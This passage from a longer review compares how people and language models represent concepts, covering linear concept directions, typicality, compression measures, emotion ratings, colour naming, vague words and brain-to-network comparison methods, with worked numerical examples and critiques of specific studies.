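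This requirement implies that every animal word must have exactly the same score along the direction. If "dog" scored 3 and "cat" scored 2.5, adding one unit of the direction would multiply the odds of "dog" against "cat" by exp(0.5), or about 1.65, which would violate the requirement. In a perfect representation, a cat is therefore as much an animal as a dog is. Park and colleagues did not expect training to produce identical scores, but they predicted that the scores of animal words would cluster tightly, far from those of other words.

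They tested this on Gemma-2B with 593 noun categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words into nested categories. For each category, they estimated a direction from 70 percent of its words and tested it on the other 30 percent. On a scale where a perfect member scores 1, the held-out words averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the vectors among the words, the held-out words scored close to 0, so the result depends on meaning.

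Steering the model by adding the direction from PLANT to ANIMAL multiplied the odds of an animal word against a plant word by about 170 on average, and left the odds of a mammal word against a reptile word almost unchanged on average. But the standard deviation for the mammal and reptile pairs was large, so the odds for an individual pair commonly rose or fell by a factor of about three. Membership is therefore roughly all-or-none in this model, with some differences among members. Further tests could check whether these differences follow typicality, for example whether "robin" scores higher than "penguin" as a bird.

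The study can't show whether the model has sharp boundaries, because its method assumes them. WordNet either lists a word under a category or doesn't, and the study's definition of a perfect direction relies on that list. A better test would estimate the FURNITURE direction from clear cases and then measure where a borderline case, such as "bookend", falls along it.

Park and colleagues also predicted how nested categories should be arranged. The vector for MAMMAL should be the vector for ANIMAL plus a part at right angles to it, so making a word more animal-like does not make it more mammal-like than bird-like. This is close to defining a mammal as an animal that meets extra conditions. It also has the weakness that Hampton found in nested definitions, because it cannot account for people's view that a car seat is a chair but not furniture.

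Critics doubted that the right angles had anything to do with meaning. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense* found the same arrangement for categories made of random words, and *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* found it even in vectors that had never been trained. The second paper explains why with a made-up category, the "blegg". Suppose six words have vectors at right angles to one another, so that each can be written as a single 1 and five 0s. If we arbitrarily call the first three words bleggs and treat the first as a subtype, the average of the three gives (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0, 0, 0) for BLEGG, and the subtype is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). The difference between them is (⅔, −⅓, −⅓, 0, 0, 0), and its dot product with BLEGG is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0, so the two are at right angles. Park's method first transforms the word vectors in a way that pushes them towards right angles, so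 almost any categories will give a result close to this.

Park and colleagues replied with a stricter control. The blegg result depends on the subtype's words also being among the words that define the category, so they estimated each category from its own random sample of words. The right angles then disappeared for shuffled vectors but remained for the real ones. This is a good answer to the objection about nesting, but it does not support their other main claim, that sets such as mammals, birds and fish form the corners of a geometric shape, because random categories form such shapes too.

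Park's method handles only single-token concepts. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) extends the result with a method that also works for multi-token names, such as Babe Ruth as a member of the category of baseball players. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) attributes the arrangement to which words tend to appear together in text.

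*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) comes closer still to the classical view. It gives each attribute a direction and a threshold, and treats a concept as the region where a vector passes all the relevant thresholds, so each threshold is a necessary condition and all of them together are sufficient. Xiong used this method to recover which WordNet categories fall under which others, and reached an F1 score of 77 out of 100 for animals. F1 combines the share of proposed relations that were correct with the share of true relations that the method found. Definitions of this kind therefore recover much of the structure of WordNet, which people built from strict "is a kind of" relations. Everyday categories are less strict and would be a harder test.

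### Clear concepts and contested ones

Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) compared concepts that people easily tell apart with one whose boundary they dispute in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*. They used three pairs of classes, with 100 texts per class: sentences about computer science and sentences from Shakespeare, sentences about two branches of computer science, and tweets that annotators had labelled as hate speech or not. For each pair, they divided the average distance between texts of different classes by the average distance between texts of the same class. A ratio of 1 means no separation.

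For computer science and Shakespeare, the ratio was 1.41 in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and 1.49 in BERT, an older model from Google. For the two branches, it was 1.36 in GPT-OSS-20B and 1.51 in BERT. For hate speech, it was 1.01 in both models, and asking them to classify the text as hate speech did not increase the separation. Ponde and colleagues conclude that separation inside a network weakens as a distinction becomes less clear to people.

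But the hate speech pair also differed from the others in subject matter. All its tweets were about the 2020 US election, while the other pairs were about different topics, and sentences about different topics have different vectors. The researchers used a single source to avoid differences in style, but they did not also test a clear distinction within a single source. If tweets supporting Joe Biden and tweets supporting Donald Trump also gave a ratio near 1, the low ratio for hate speech would be little evidence about its fuzzy boundary.

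The ratio can also miss a distinction that a probe would easily detect. GPT-OSS-20B's vectors have 2,880 numbers. Suppose two classes differ in only one number, by 4 units, and every number varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1. Two items of the same class are then about 75.9 units apart, and two items of different classes are about 76.0 apart, a ratio of 1.001. But a cut-off halfway between the classes on that one number would sort 98 percent of items correctly. Ponde and colleagues accept that a lack of separation does not make classification impossible, and describe their findings as indicative. They examined only the last layer and whole classes, so the results don't show where a model places a borderline tweet.

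### Groups that match, typicality that doesn't

The largest comparison between human categories and model vectors is *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025). Shani, Soffer and colleagues digitised ratings from two of Rosch's studies and from McCloskey and Glucksberg's, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories. They then extracted vectors for these items from more than 40 models with 300 million to 72 billion parameters. From each model they took the stored embeddings and the vectors at every layer when the item appeared in the sentence "This is a …".

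They then grouped the items with k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each item to the nearest of a chosen number of centres, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats until nothing changes. They scored how well these groups matched the human categories on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The average score at each model's best layer was about 0.55. BERT, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60 and equalled or beat models a hundred times its size. Word2Vec, a 2013 system that gives each word one fixed vector, did about as well as current models.

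Shani and colleagues report that the stored embeddings alone averaged about 0.45, which is inconsistent with their breakdown by dataset, where no model scores above 0.29 and many score below 0.05. Choosing the best layer for each model also slightly inflates the 0.55. The models' vectors do contain information about human categories, but how much is less certain than the headline figure suggests.

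Other work supports the basic finding. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2024) sorted 1,112 concepts into 18 categories by comparing each one with the average vector of the other members of each category. With vectors from language models, this method chose the right category about 90 percent of the time. This test is easier because the program is given each category's members in advance. The study also left out concepts that belonged to more than one category, which removed some of the cases most relevant to fuzzy boundaries. K-means has a similar limitation because it puts every item wholly into one group, so it cannot represent an item such as a bookend as a partial member.

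The match was much weaker for typicality. Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's vector was to the vector for its category's name, such as "robin" to "bird", and compared the resulting order with people's ratings. For most models the correlation was below 0.2. Word2Vec did better, at 0.35 to 0.44 depending on the dataset, and BERT scored between 0.25 and 0.38 with its stored embeddings. The layers that matched people's categories best generally matched typicality worse. Noise in the human data probably doesn't explain the weak match, because Rosch's average ratings were very stable.

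Closeness to the category's name is a questionable measure of typicality, however. The vector for "furniture" reflects how people use that word, which differs from how they use "chair". In the sentence that the researchers used, the category becomes "This is a furniture", which is not even grammatical. Closeness to the average of the category's members would be a better test of whether a model has something like a prototype. (The captions of the paper's detailed tables in fact describe closeness to the centre of a group, which leaves some doubt about which of the two the figures measure.)

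Vectors also contain much besides meaning. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* tested analogies about the form of words, such as "code" is to "coding" as "dance" is to "dancing". A method that isolated spelling information got about 80 percent of them right, compared with about 30 percent for the raw vectors, where other information interfered. Similarly, information about spelling or grammar could obscure typicality when it is measured by the distance between raw vectors.

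Some models also split many items into pieces. Meta's Llama models use about 2.2 tokens per item in the data. If a model splits "bookend" into "book" and "end", there is no reason to expect the average of the two stored embeddings to resemble a vector for "bookend", because no layer has yet combined them. Word2Vec, by contrast, has one vector for the whole word. Shani and colleagues found no link between the number of tokens and their results, so splitting is probably a minor factor.

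Earlier studies of model vectors, which Gupta, Haarer and colleagues review in *Cross-Language Typicality Effects in a Multilingual Large Language Model*, found somewhat closer matches. Word2Vec's average correlation with people's typicality rankings was 0.29 across 16 categories, and larger, more recent models reached about 0.40 or slightly more.

Gupta and colleagues directly asked GPT-4o-mini to rate how typical items were of eight categories in five languages, each time in the role of an adult from the country concerned. They compared its ratings with data from people who had listed members of each category, counting the items that more people listed as more typical. The correlations were 0.74 for French, 0.69 for English, 0.46 for German, 0.44 for Spanish and 0.17 for Portuguese. The Portuguese data came from children, which may explain the low figure. The correlation between French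 and English speakers was 0.71, though that comparison used only the few items common to all five lists.

GPT-4o-mini may have seen such lists during training, and it is not one of the models Shani studied. Still, a model can evidently produce human-like typicality ratings, so its numbers must encode typicality in some form. The low correlations show that the distance between two raw vectors is a poor way to read out that information, but they don't show that models lack it.

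### Do models compress more than people do?

Shani and colleagues' most striking claim is that models compress concepts more efficiently than people do, and lose meaning as a result. They measure efficiency with a cost that has two parts:

cost = bits + β × spread

The bits measure how much knowing an item's group narrows down which item it is. If eight items fall into two groups of four, knowing the group narrows eight possibilities to four, which is one bit. One group of eight gives 0 bits, and eight groups of one give 3. The spread is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its group. Fewer, larger groups lower the bits but increase the spread. Shani and colleagues set the weight β to 1 and found that the groups k-means produced from the models' vectors always had a lower cost than the human categories. They conclude that models are biased towards compression, while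 people keep "inefficient" concepts that are richer and more flexible.

The study measures spread using the model's vectors, for the human categories as well as for the model's groups. The human categories are almost bound to have a larger spread, because k-means is designed to minimize spread in that space and they were not.

Suppose a model places four animals on a line, with the sparrow at 0, the bat at 2, the whale at 8 and the trout at 10. K-means groups the sparrow with the bat and the whale with the trout. Each animal is 1 unit from the centre of its group, so the spread (the mean squared distance from the centre) is 1. Adding 1 bit for the grouping gives a score of 2, where lower is better. People who divide the animals into mammals and others put the bat with the whale and the sparrow with the trout, which raises the spread to 17 and the score to 18. But suppose that in people's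 minds the sparrow is at 0, the trout at 2, the whale at 8 and the bat at 10. With those positions, the human categories score 2 and the model's groups score 18.

The human categories are also at a disadvantage on bits. For a given number of groups, the bits are highest when the groups are equal in size. Rosch's ten categories had 50 to 60 items each, which gives them nearly the maximum of 3.32 bits for ten groups. Rosch chose the length of the lists, so the near-equal sizes reflect her experiment rather than human concepts. The experiment may also partly explain the finding that human categories have higher entropy, a measure of how varied their contents are.

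The groups also come from k-means, which would find ten groups in any set of vectors. A language model does not itself divide its vocabulary into ten groups. Comparing scores across models means little unless the models share a common scale, because doubling every number in a model's vectors quadruples the spread without changing which items are alike.

A fair test would measure people and models in the same way. Researchers could build a space from people's similarity judgments and measure how far people's categories fall short of the best possible groups in that space. They could then ask a model to sort the same items in words and measure how far its answers fall short of the best groups in its own vectors. Noga Zaslavsky and colleagues did something like the first half when they scored the colour words of many languages in a space based on human colour perception. They found the words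 close to the most efficient possible, which makes it doubtful that human categories are inefficient in general.

Shani and colleagues also followed one model, OLMo-7B, through 57 stages of training. The match between its groups and human categories rose from almost nothing to about 0.45 in roughly the first fifth of training and then improved slowly, while the best-matching layer moved from the 29th to the 23rd. This finding does not depend on the cost formula. Across 13 models, they found no reliable connection between the cost and scores on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. They take this as a sign that people's apparent inefficiency serves flexibility, but a lack of connection among models is not evidence about people. They acknowledge that their measures are "one lens among many".

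### Definitions, boundaries and symbols in a network

The claim that concepts are definitions fits fairly well with how models handle strict hierarchies, as Xiong's and Park's results show. But those results come from a database with strict categories and from methods designed to find strict structure. Nobody has found a list of defining conditions for FURNITURE in a network or in a person.

How sharp a concept's boundary is depends on how steeply the model's probabilities change. Suppose that the score for "yes, he is tall" minus the score for "no" rises steadily with a man's height and passes zero at 175 cm. If it rises by 0.2 for each centimetre, the model says "yes" for a man of 177 cm with a probability of 0.60. If it rises by 5, the probability is 0.99995, and the boundary is very sharp. Both are possible in the same kind of network, so representing a concept with vectors doesn't in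 itself make it fuzzy. The formula never gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1, like one of the curves that Hampton considered for degrees of membership, but this matters less here because the probability of saying "yes" is not a degree of membership.

A language model reads and writes discrete symbols called tokens. If it writes out intermediate steps before answering, those tokens are also part of its computation. Between input and output, the model uses continuous vectors, but these can encode structure such as who chases whom, as the example from McCoy and colleagues showed. A network can therefore follow a rule exactly on one task and give graded responses on another, and the form of its vectors does not determine which it will do.

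A fuller answer would need a complete account of how a model decides whether a bookend is furniture, and researchers do not have one. Anthropic's interpretability team writes of current models on its web page that "nobody really knows how they work internally". In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained why a team at Google DeepMind had stopped pursuing complete understanding and turned to work that it could check against practical goals. Nanda cited Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model can tell that it is being tested, in which simple steering had worked better than more complex methods. But while steering can show that a direction for FURNITURE affects whether a model calls a bookend furniture, it cannot rule out other influences inside the model.

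## People and AI systems given the same items

Researchers can give people and AI models the same items and compare their answers, even when they can't examine the internal workings of either.

### Emotions as clouds of ratings

*Too Categorical to be Human* (2025, revised 2026), a study from Pennsylvania State University, gave people and language models the same items about 15 emotions, including guilt, shame, anger and frustration. The team assembled 270 short descriptions of everyday situations, 14 to 25 for each emotion. A language model drafted most of them, and people checked and corrected the drafts. The team then asked 72 Americans and eight language models to imagine being in a situation and feeling the named emotion, and to rate the experience on 17 scales, such as how pleasant the situation was, how fair its cause was, and how responsible they felt for it. The scales come from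 appraisal theory, which holds that emotions arise from how people evaluate their circumstances.

The 17 ratings of a situation define a point in a 17-dimensional space, so all the guilt situations form a cloud of points. For people, each point is an average of about 3.7 participants' ratings. The more varied an emotion concept is, the looser its cloud should be, and the more it shades into its neighbours, the more its cloud should overlap theirs.

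The team measured the distance between two clouds as the least average movement needed to turn one into the other. Suppose there is only one scale, for responsibility, and two guilt situations score 8 and 10 while two shame situations score 5 and 7. Moving 5 to 8 and 7 to 10 turns shame into guilt with the least movement, so the distance is 3. To measure the spread within an emotion, the team split its cloud into random halves and measured the distance between them, which is 2 here for both emotions. The separation ratio is the distance between emotions divided by the spread within them, here 1.5. If the guilt situations scored 8.9 and 9.1 and the shame situations 5.9 and 6.1, the distance would still be 3, but the spread would be 0.2 and the ratio 15.

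Averaged over all the emotions, the ratio was 1.29 for people and between 1.90 and 2.53 for the models. The models' emotions were further apart and more tightly clustered than people's. These two findings are not fully independent, because the team had rescaled the ratings so that each scale had the same total variation, and less variation within emotions therefore meant more between them. Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, the newest models from Google and OpenAI in the study, had the highest ratios, so newer models do not seem to be moving closer to people.

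The team also trained a simple program to predict the emotion from the ratings. Its average F1 score was 0.26 with people's ratings and between 0.63 and 0.80 with the models', where random guessing would give about 0.07. With people's ratings, the program labeled half of the disgust situations as contempt and 47 percent of the shame situations as guilt, compared with 17 and 23 percent with the models' ratings. Another program, which chose between only two emotions, was right 76 percent of the time with people's ratings and 94 to 97 percent of the time with the models'.

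### How much of the difference is noise

People's ratings contain more random error than a model's, and this error spreads a cloud out. Each participant had to give 510 ratings, which took about an hour, and only 41 of the 72 passed the checks on attention and completeness. The averaged ratings had a reliability of 0.44, where 1 is perfect. By the standard formula for the reliability of averages, two participants' ratings of the same situations would correlate at only about 0.18.

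The team tried two ways of allowing for this. First, they estimated what the ratio for people would be with more raters. It was 1.09 with one person's ratings for each situation and 1.29 with everyone's, and the trend pointed to 1.39 for an unlimited number of raters. Second, they added random error to the models' ratings, equal in size to the error expected in people's averages. The models' ratios then fell to between 1.51 and 1.80, and their F1 scores to between 0.52 and 0.69. Every model still separated the emotions more sharply than people did, although for one, QwQ 32B, the spread within emotions was reliably smaller than people's in only three of five attempts.

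The direction of the difference therefore seems secure, but its size is uncertain. Averaged over the eight models, about nine tenths of the original gap in the ratio remains when the ratio is estimated for unlimited raters, but only about two fifths remains when error is added to the models.

Differences between people also partly reflect stable ways of judging situations. The team split the situations each participant had rated into two halves and measured how far the participant's ratings departed from other people's in each half. The departures in the two halves correlated at 0.66. Because different people rated different situations, the cloud for guilt could be loose even if each participant judged all cases of guilt alike, just as people's sharp but different cut-offs for "tall" can produce a smooth average.

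The estimate for unlimited raters also bears on this possibility, because averaging over more people cancels stable personal differences as well as careless answers. If every individual had tight clouds, the estimated spread should have shrunk towards zero. It fell from 4.36 with one rater to 3.60 with all of them and levelled off at an estimated 3.34 with unlimited raters, compared with 2.15 to 2.80 for the models. People's ratings therefore seem to vary more than the models' from one guilt situation to another, but this conclusion rests on extrapolating from fewer than four raters to infinitely many.

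The test with pairs of emotions lacks even this protection. It pooled individual ratings from all the participants, whereas each model was a single rater with one way of using the scales. A fairer test would have the same person rate all 270 situations, which would take about nine hours at the participants' pace.

The models also resembled one another. For the same emotion, the clouds of two models were 2.37 apart on average, compared with 4.14 for two random groups of participants. The distance between models rose to 3.76 after the team added error to the models' ratings. Models from the same company were not noticeably more alike than models from different companies. The team suggests that the models resemble one another because their training text overlaps.

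### Named emotions and unnamed ones

The study measured how much situations of guilt differ from one another, and how much guilt differs from shame, according to people and models. It did not test borderline cases, so it doesn't show where either group would place the boundary. The instructions named the emotion, so nobody had to decide whether a situation counted as guilt, and the team removed or rewrote situations that could suggest more than one emotion.

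In a further test, the team left the emotion's name out of the models' instructions and had another model read their descriptions of how they felt and pick the closest of the 15 emotions. It picked the intended emotion 53 percent of the time on average. It never picked contempt, and often picked frustration when the team had intended something else. The models' ratios ranged from 1.47 to 2.01, so they still separated the emotions more sharply than people, who had seen the names. The models thus often drew the lines between emotions in different places than the designers did. The team didn't run this version with people, so we don't know how often people would have disagreed with the designers.

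Other changes to the instructions made little difference. Asking the models to answer as someone from Japan or Nigeria barely changed the ratios. Asking them to answer as someone with a particular personality, such as disagreeable or anxious, spread the clouds out but usually moved them further from people's ratings.

### When the sharpness appears

Developers first train a language model to predict huge amounts of text, then train it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. To find out when emotions become distinct, the team tested six versions of Olmo 3, a small open model whose developers publish copies saved during training.

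The spread within each emotion was smaller than people's in all six versions of the model. The distance between emotions was also smaller than people's at first. It grew most after a middle stage of training on text rich in reasoning, and later training to follow instructions barely changed it. That later training did concentrate more of the model's probability on a single rating.

This is some evidence that the separation does not come from the training that turns a model into a polite assistant. In the early results, though, tight clouds that lie close together may only mean that the model gave similar ratings to everything, not that it has a sharp concept of guilt. The team also recorded only the most probable rating in each case, which hides the uncertainty that a fuzzy concept might produce. If a model gave 8 a probability of 40 percent and 5 a probability of 35 percent, the analysis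 counted the answer as 8. And the evidence comes from one family of small models.

### Short codes for colours

Separate, compact categories can be an advantage in communication. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, treated a language's colour words as a code that a speaker uses to tell a listener about a colour. A good code is simple but still lets the listener work out which colour the speaker means. The information bottleneck, a principle from information theory, expresses this as a quantity to make as small as possible:

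complexity − β × accuracy

Complexity is the number of bits of information a word carries about what the speaker has in mind, and accuracy is the number of bits it carries about the actual colour. The number β sets the weight given to accuracy relative to complexity.

Suppose that only red, orange, green and blue exist, that they are equally common, and that perception is uncertain. When a speaker has red in mind, the actual colour is red with a probability of 70 percent and orange with a probability of 30 percent. The same uncertainty applies the other way round, and between green and blue. A language with two words, each covering two colours, has a complexity of one bit however it groups them. If one word covers red and orange and the other green and blue, the accuracy is also one bit, because hearing a word rules out half of the colours. If one word covers red and green and the other orange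 and blue, the accuracy is only 0.12 bits, because the listener can never rule out any colour. A speaker who has red in mind, for example, may have seen orange. The first language is far more efficient because it is more accurate at the same complexity.

Each value of β has a best possible code, and these codes form a curve that no language can outperform. Zaslavsky and colleagues found that the colour words of human languages lie close to this curve. The languages differ mostly in where they fall along it, with some using simpler systems and others more precise ones. A code can also be probabilistic, so naming can be efficient without sharp boundaries, even if speakers sometimes call a colour between green and blue "green" and sometimes "blue".

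Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, tested 39 language models on 330 standard colour samples. They gave each model the amounts of red, green and blue in a sample as three numbers and had it choose from a fixed list of English colour words. Models that could process images also received the samples as coloured squares. Google's Gemini 2.0 and the largest version of its open model Gemma 3 came close to the way English speakers name colours. Many others made fewer distinctions than English speakers do, although they had trained on vast amounts of English. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions generally did better, but some very large ones did poorly.

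Olmo 2's resemblance to English naming improved only slightly while the model was learning to predict text, and most while it was being trained to follow instructions. In Olmo 3, the newer model used in the emotion study, the separation of emotions appeared earlier in training. The two models differ in size as well as generation, but the contrast suggests that a model's categories can become sharp and become human-like at different points in training.

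### Colour words passed down a chain

A model that names colours as English speakers do may just be repeating its training text. To look for a more general tendency, Imel and Zaslavsky adapted a 2013 experiment in which people learned invented colour words. In the original, the first participant in each chain learned randomly assigned words for a sample of colours, then named all 330 colours. The next participant learned from a sample of those answers, and so on for thirteen generations. Mistakes and guesses gradually shifted the naming systems toward those that people found easiest to learn, and the initially random systems came to resemble those of real languages.

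Imel and Zaslavsky put four of the better models through similar chains. Each model saw lists of three numbers paired with invented words such as "Tovo", with no hint that the numbers stood for colours. All four models' naming systems moved close to the curve within about four generations. Only Gemini 2.0 developed systems as varied in complexity as those of human languages, while the other three settled on simple ones. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, had produced efficient colour words in small artificial networks by combining such chains with practice in communicating, which the language models did not need.

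Imel and Zaslavsky conclude that the models have a learning bias towards efficient categories and are not merely copying English. The invented words rule out simple copying, but the models may still have recognised the numbers as colours, since such codes are common in online text. In a test with circles that varied in size and in the angle of a line inside them, Gemini struggled with numbers and formed orderly categories only when it saw pictures. All the models also did badly at naming colours in English when the researchers switched to coordinates designed to reflect which colours look similar to people. The models' knowledge of colour therefore seems to be tied to particular number formats, whereas a person's judgement of similarity doesn't depend on the coordinates an experimenter chooses.

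These results appear to conflict with Shani and colleagues' claim that human categories are less efficient than models'. But the colour studies measure how well a listener recovers a colour, in a space based on human vision. Shani and colleagues had no such external target and used the models' own vectors, which put human categories at a disadvantage.

The two studies do agree that models often use simpler categories than people. But a simpler code is not necessarily more efficient. Among the 39 models, some smaller ones had codes that were simpler than English and further from the curve, so they lost more accuracy than their simplicity required. Being near the curve also does not show that a model's boundary between green and blue is as gradual as people's.

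### Vague words for amounts

Words such as "few" and "many" have borderline cases that researchers can place on a scale by counting objects. For *VAQUUM*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2025) showed 203 people photographs containing 2 to 100 objects. Participants used a slider to rate the accuracy of sentences such as "There are many apples in the image", giving 20,300 ratings in total. Average ratings for "many" and "a lot of" rose gradually with the number of objects, while those for "few" and "a few" fell.

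The researchers then tested five models that process both images and text, in three ways. First, they asked each model to describe the amount of something, such as apples, and calculated the probability it gave to each sentence. In two models from the LLaVA family, these probabilities changed with the number of objects roughly as people's ratings did, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.54. In the other three models, the probabilities had little or no relation to people's ratings. Even in the LLaVA models, the resemblance disappeared when the question was about the image in general and didn't mention amounts.

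Next, the researchers asked the models for a rating from 0 to 100. The models that gave numbers mostly chose the extremes, even though the instructions listed every multiple of five as an option. The LLaVA models rated "some" as accurate however many objects there were, perhaps because "some" can mean "at least one". When the researchers instead offered all the sentences as options in a multiple-choice question, "some" became less likely as the number of objects grew.

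The same model can thus look graded in one test and nearly all-or-none in another, even with the same picture and sentence. The slider ratings showed that people's judgements of "many" change gradually, which a yes-or-no question might have hidden. The study used small models from 2023 and 2024, so their low correlations are weak evidence about current systems. The effect of question type matters more, because researchers have to choose a type of question whenever they compare people with models.

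### Turning "slightly" into a number

An AI system that follows instructions has to turn vague words into exact actions. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, instructions such as "Architects should spend slightly more time on innovation" and had it set the percentage of time. The instructions differed only in the word of degree, which was one of ten from "slightly" to "drastically". Tabach ran each instruction 30 times.

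The ten words produced only five typical answers. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all led to 50 percent, while "drastically" and "dramatically" led to 70 percent. "Moderately" led to 45 percent, less than "slightly", perhaps because the model took it as advice to be moderate. For each of the four weakest words, all 30 runs gave the same answer, but the model was set to always pick the most probable next token, so the runs amount to little more than one answer. Allowing some randomness spread out the answers but didn't restore the distinctions between the words.

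These instructions didn't include how much time the architects already spent on innovation, so "slightly more" had no definite answer. When Tabach stated the current percentage, it affected the answers more overall than the choice of word did. When that percentage was 0 or 5, weak and strong words led to answers about 40 percentage points apart. At 75 percent, all ten words led to an answer of 80 percent. At 89 percent, the model took no action in 121 of 300 runs, usually pointing out that the percentages had to add up to 100.

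People might not do much better. They would also have to make smaller changes when there was less room, and some might treat "slightly" and "marginally" as the same. Tabach plans a survey of people using the same words but has not yet reported one. So far, the experiment shows that one model drew few distinctions among words of degree and gave answers that fell into steps where a smooth scale was possible.

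### Free answers and direct questions

The difference between people and models can also depend on whether a question is open-ended. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models to list four things that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice". They sorted the answers into things people can sense or do, feelings and inner states, social matters, and mere word associations, then compared how often each type came up for each noun in the models' answers and in people's.

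The models gave more word associations than people did and mentioned feelings less often. The best model's correlation with people was about 0.38, while the researchers estimated that two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. Larger models were not reliably closer to people, and the models resembled one another much more than they resembled people. In a second experiment, with 235 abstract words and different types of answer, the corresponding correlations were almost the same, at 0.37 and 0.92.

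The ceiling of 0.97 makes the gap look larger than it would be next to an individual person, because it compares group averages, which can agree closely even when individuals differ widely, as with Rosch's typicality ratings. The original participants in the first experiment also answered in German, while the models saw English translations. A language model sorted the answers, and when two of the researchers sorted a sample by hand, they agreed on only 69 percent of the items, though using their labels barely changed the correlations. None of this seems enough to explain a gap of this size, and the second experiment did not depend on the German words.

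The same models matched people much more closely when asked about words directly. The researchers had them rate 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as how strongly they related each word to emotion, colour or morality. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at about 0.76, against an estimated ceiling of 0.87, and larger models did better. On the 93 words that appeared in both tasks, the models reached 78 percent of the human ceiling when they gave ratings but only 32 percent when they answered freely. The models could evidently report that a word relates to feelings, but they seldom mentioned feelings unprompted.

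The researchers also analyzed two versions of Gemma 3 with sparse autoencoders, whose dictionary entries they call features. For most scales, they found a feature whose activity correlated with people's ratings at 0.6 to 0.8. On some scales, particularly sensory ones, the feature matched people's ratings more closely than the model's own ratings did. Searching many features will produce some good matches by chance, but the result suggests that a model can encode information about a concept that barely shows in its answers.

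People and models could give closely matching answers and still encode a concept differently. A model's ratings of "many" might match people's average ratings at every number of apples even if the model calculated a smooth curve and each person applied a different exact cut-off, as could happen with "tall". Participants in Wong and colleagues' study saw each picture only once, so their answers can't easily show whether each person used an exact cut-off.

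## Comparing brain activity with network activity

Some researchers compare brain activity with network activity directly to find out whether people and AI systems that give the same answers also encode concepts alike. A scan of one brain region may contain thousands of voxels, while a language model may use 768 numbers for each item, and no voxel corresponds to any one of those numbers. Researchers therefore either compare the distances between items in the brain data with those in the network, or use the network's numbers to predict the brain's responses.

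### Comparing distances

Representational similarity analysis, which Mack's team used to compare brain activity with a fitted model, works the same way for a network:

1. Show a person a set of pictures, and record the pattern of activity that each one evokes in a region of the brain.
2. Calculate the distance between the patterns for every pair of pictures.
3. Give the network the same pictures, or descriptions of them, and calculate the distances between its vectors.
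4. Correlate the two lists of distances.

Four items make six pairs. The distances below are invented, for one brain and two networks.

| Pair | Brain | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin and penguin | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Robin and bat | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Penguin and bat | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Robin and chair | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Penguin and chair | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Bat and chair | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Correlation with the brain | | 0.95 | 0.92 |

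A bat is not a bird, but it is the closest of these four to a borderline case, and a small child might well hesitate over it. In the brain, the robin and the penguin lie close together and the bat lies further away. Network A places the bat closer to the robin than it places the penguin. Network B arranges the three animals the same way the brain does, yet it gets the lower score.

This happens because the correlation depends mostly on the largest distances in the list, which are those between the animals and the chair. Network A gets these right, so it scores well despite misplacing the bat. Without the chair, network A's correlation with the brain falls to −0.50 and network B's rises to 1. Many researchers correlate the ranks of the distances instead of the distances themselves. Here, that would put network B ahead, with 0.94 to network A's 0.85, but 0.85 would still look like a good match.

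Larger experiments can make the problem worse. Suppose a researcher uses 95 clear items, ten of them pieces of furniture, and five borderline items like the bookend. The 100 items form 4,950 pairs, of which only 50 compare a borderline item with a clear piece of furniture. A network could get all 50 wrong with almost no effect on its score.

### Predicting responses

The other method, linear prediction, estimates each voxel's response to a picture as a weighted sum of the network's numbers for that picture:

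response = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

A program finds the weights that work best for one set of pictures, usually with a penalty on large weights to avoid fitting noise. Researchers then use these weights to predict responses to new pictures and correlate the predictions with the actual responses. Because a voxel's response to the same picture varies between viewings, even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1. Researchers therefore estimate the highest correlation a model could reach, called the noise ceiling, and often report results as a share of it.

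Linear prediction is a looser test than a comparison of distances, because its weights can enlarge or ignore any part of the network's vector. Suppose a network stores two numbers for each item, one for wings and one for a beak. Robins and penguins are (10, 1), bats are (10, 0) and chairs are (0, 0), so a bat is 1 unit from a robin and 10 from a chair. Suppose also that a voxel responds at strength 5 to both birds and not at all to the bat or the chair. Weights of 0 for wings and 5 for the beak predict this voxel perfectly, although the voxel groups the bat with the chair and the network groups it with the birds. A good prediction shows that the network's vector contains the information needed to predict the voxel, but not that the network gives that information the same importance as the brain does.

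The choice of method can change the result considerably. Wang and colleagues applied both methods to the same electrode recordings from 20 patients who looked at 500 photographs. On the underside of the temporal lobe, 14 percent of the responsive recording sites matched the visual features of an image network when the team compared distances, and 34 percent did with linear prediction.

### Captions and the visual cortex

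In *High-level visual representations in the human brain*, Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025) used both methods to compare brain responses to photographs with a model that has only processed text. Their scans come from the Natural Scenes Dataset, a public collection in which eight people each looked at 9,000 to 10,000 photographs over 30 to 40 sessions. Each photograph already had five captions, each written by a different person. The team turned each caption into a vector with the language model MPNet and averaged the five vectors for each photograph.

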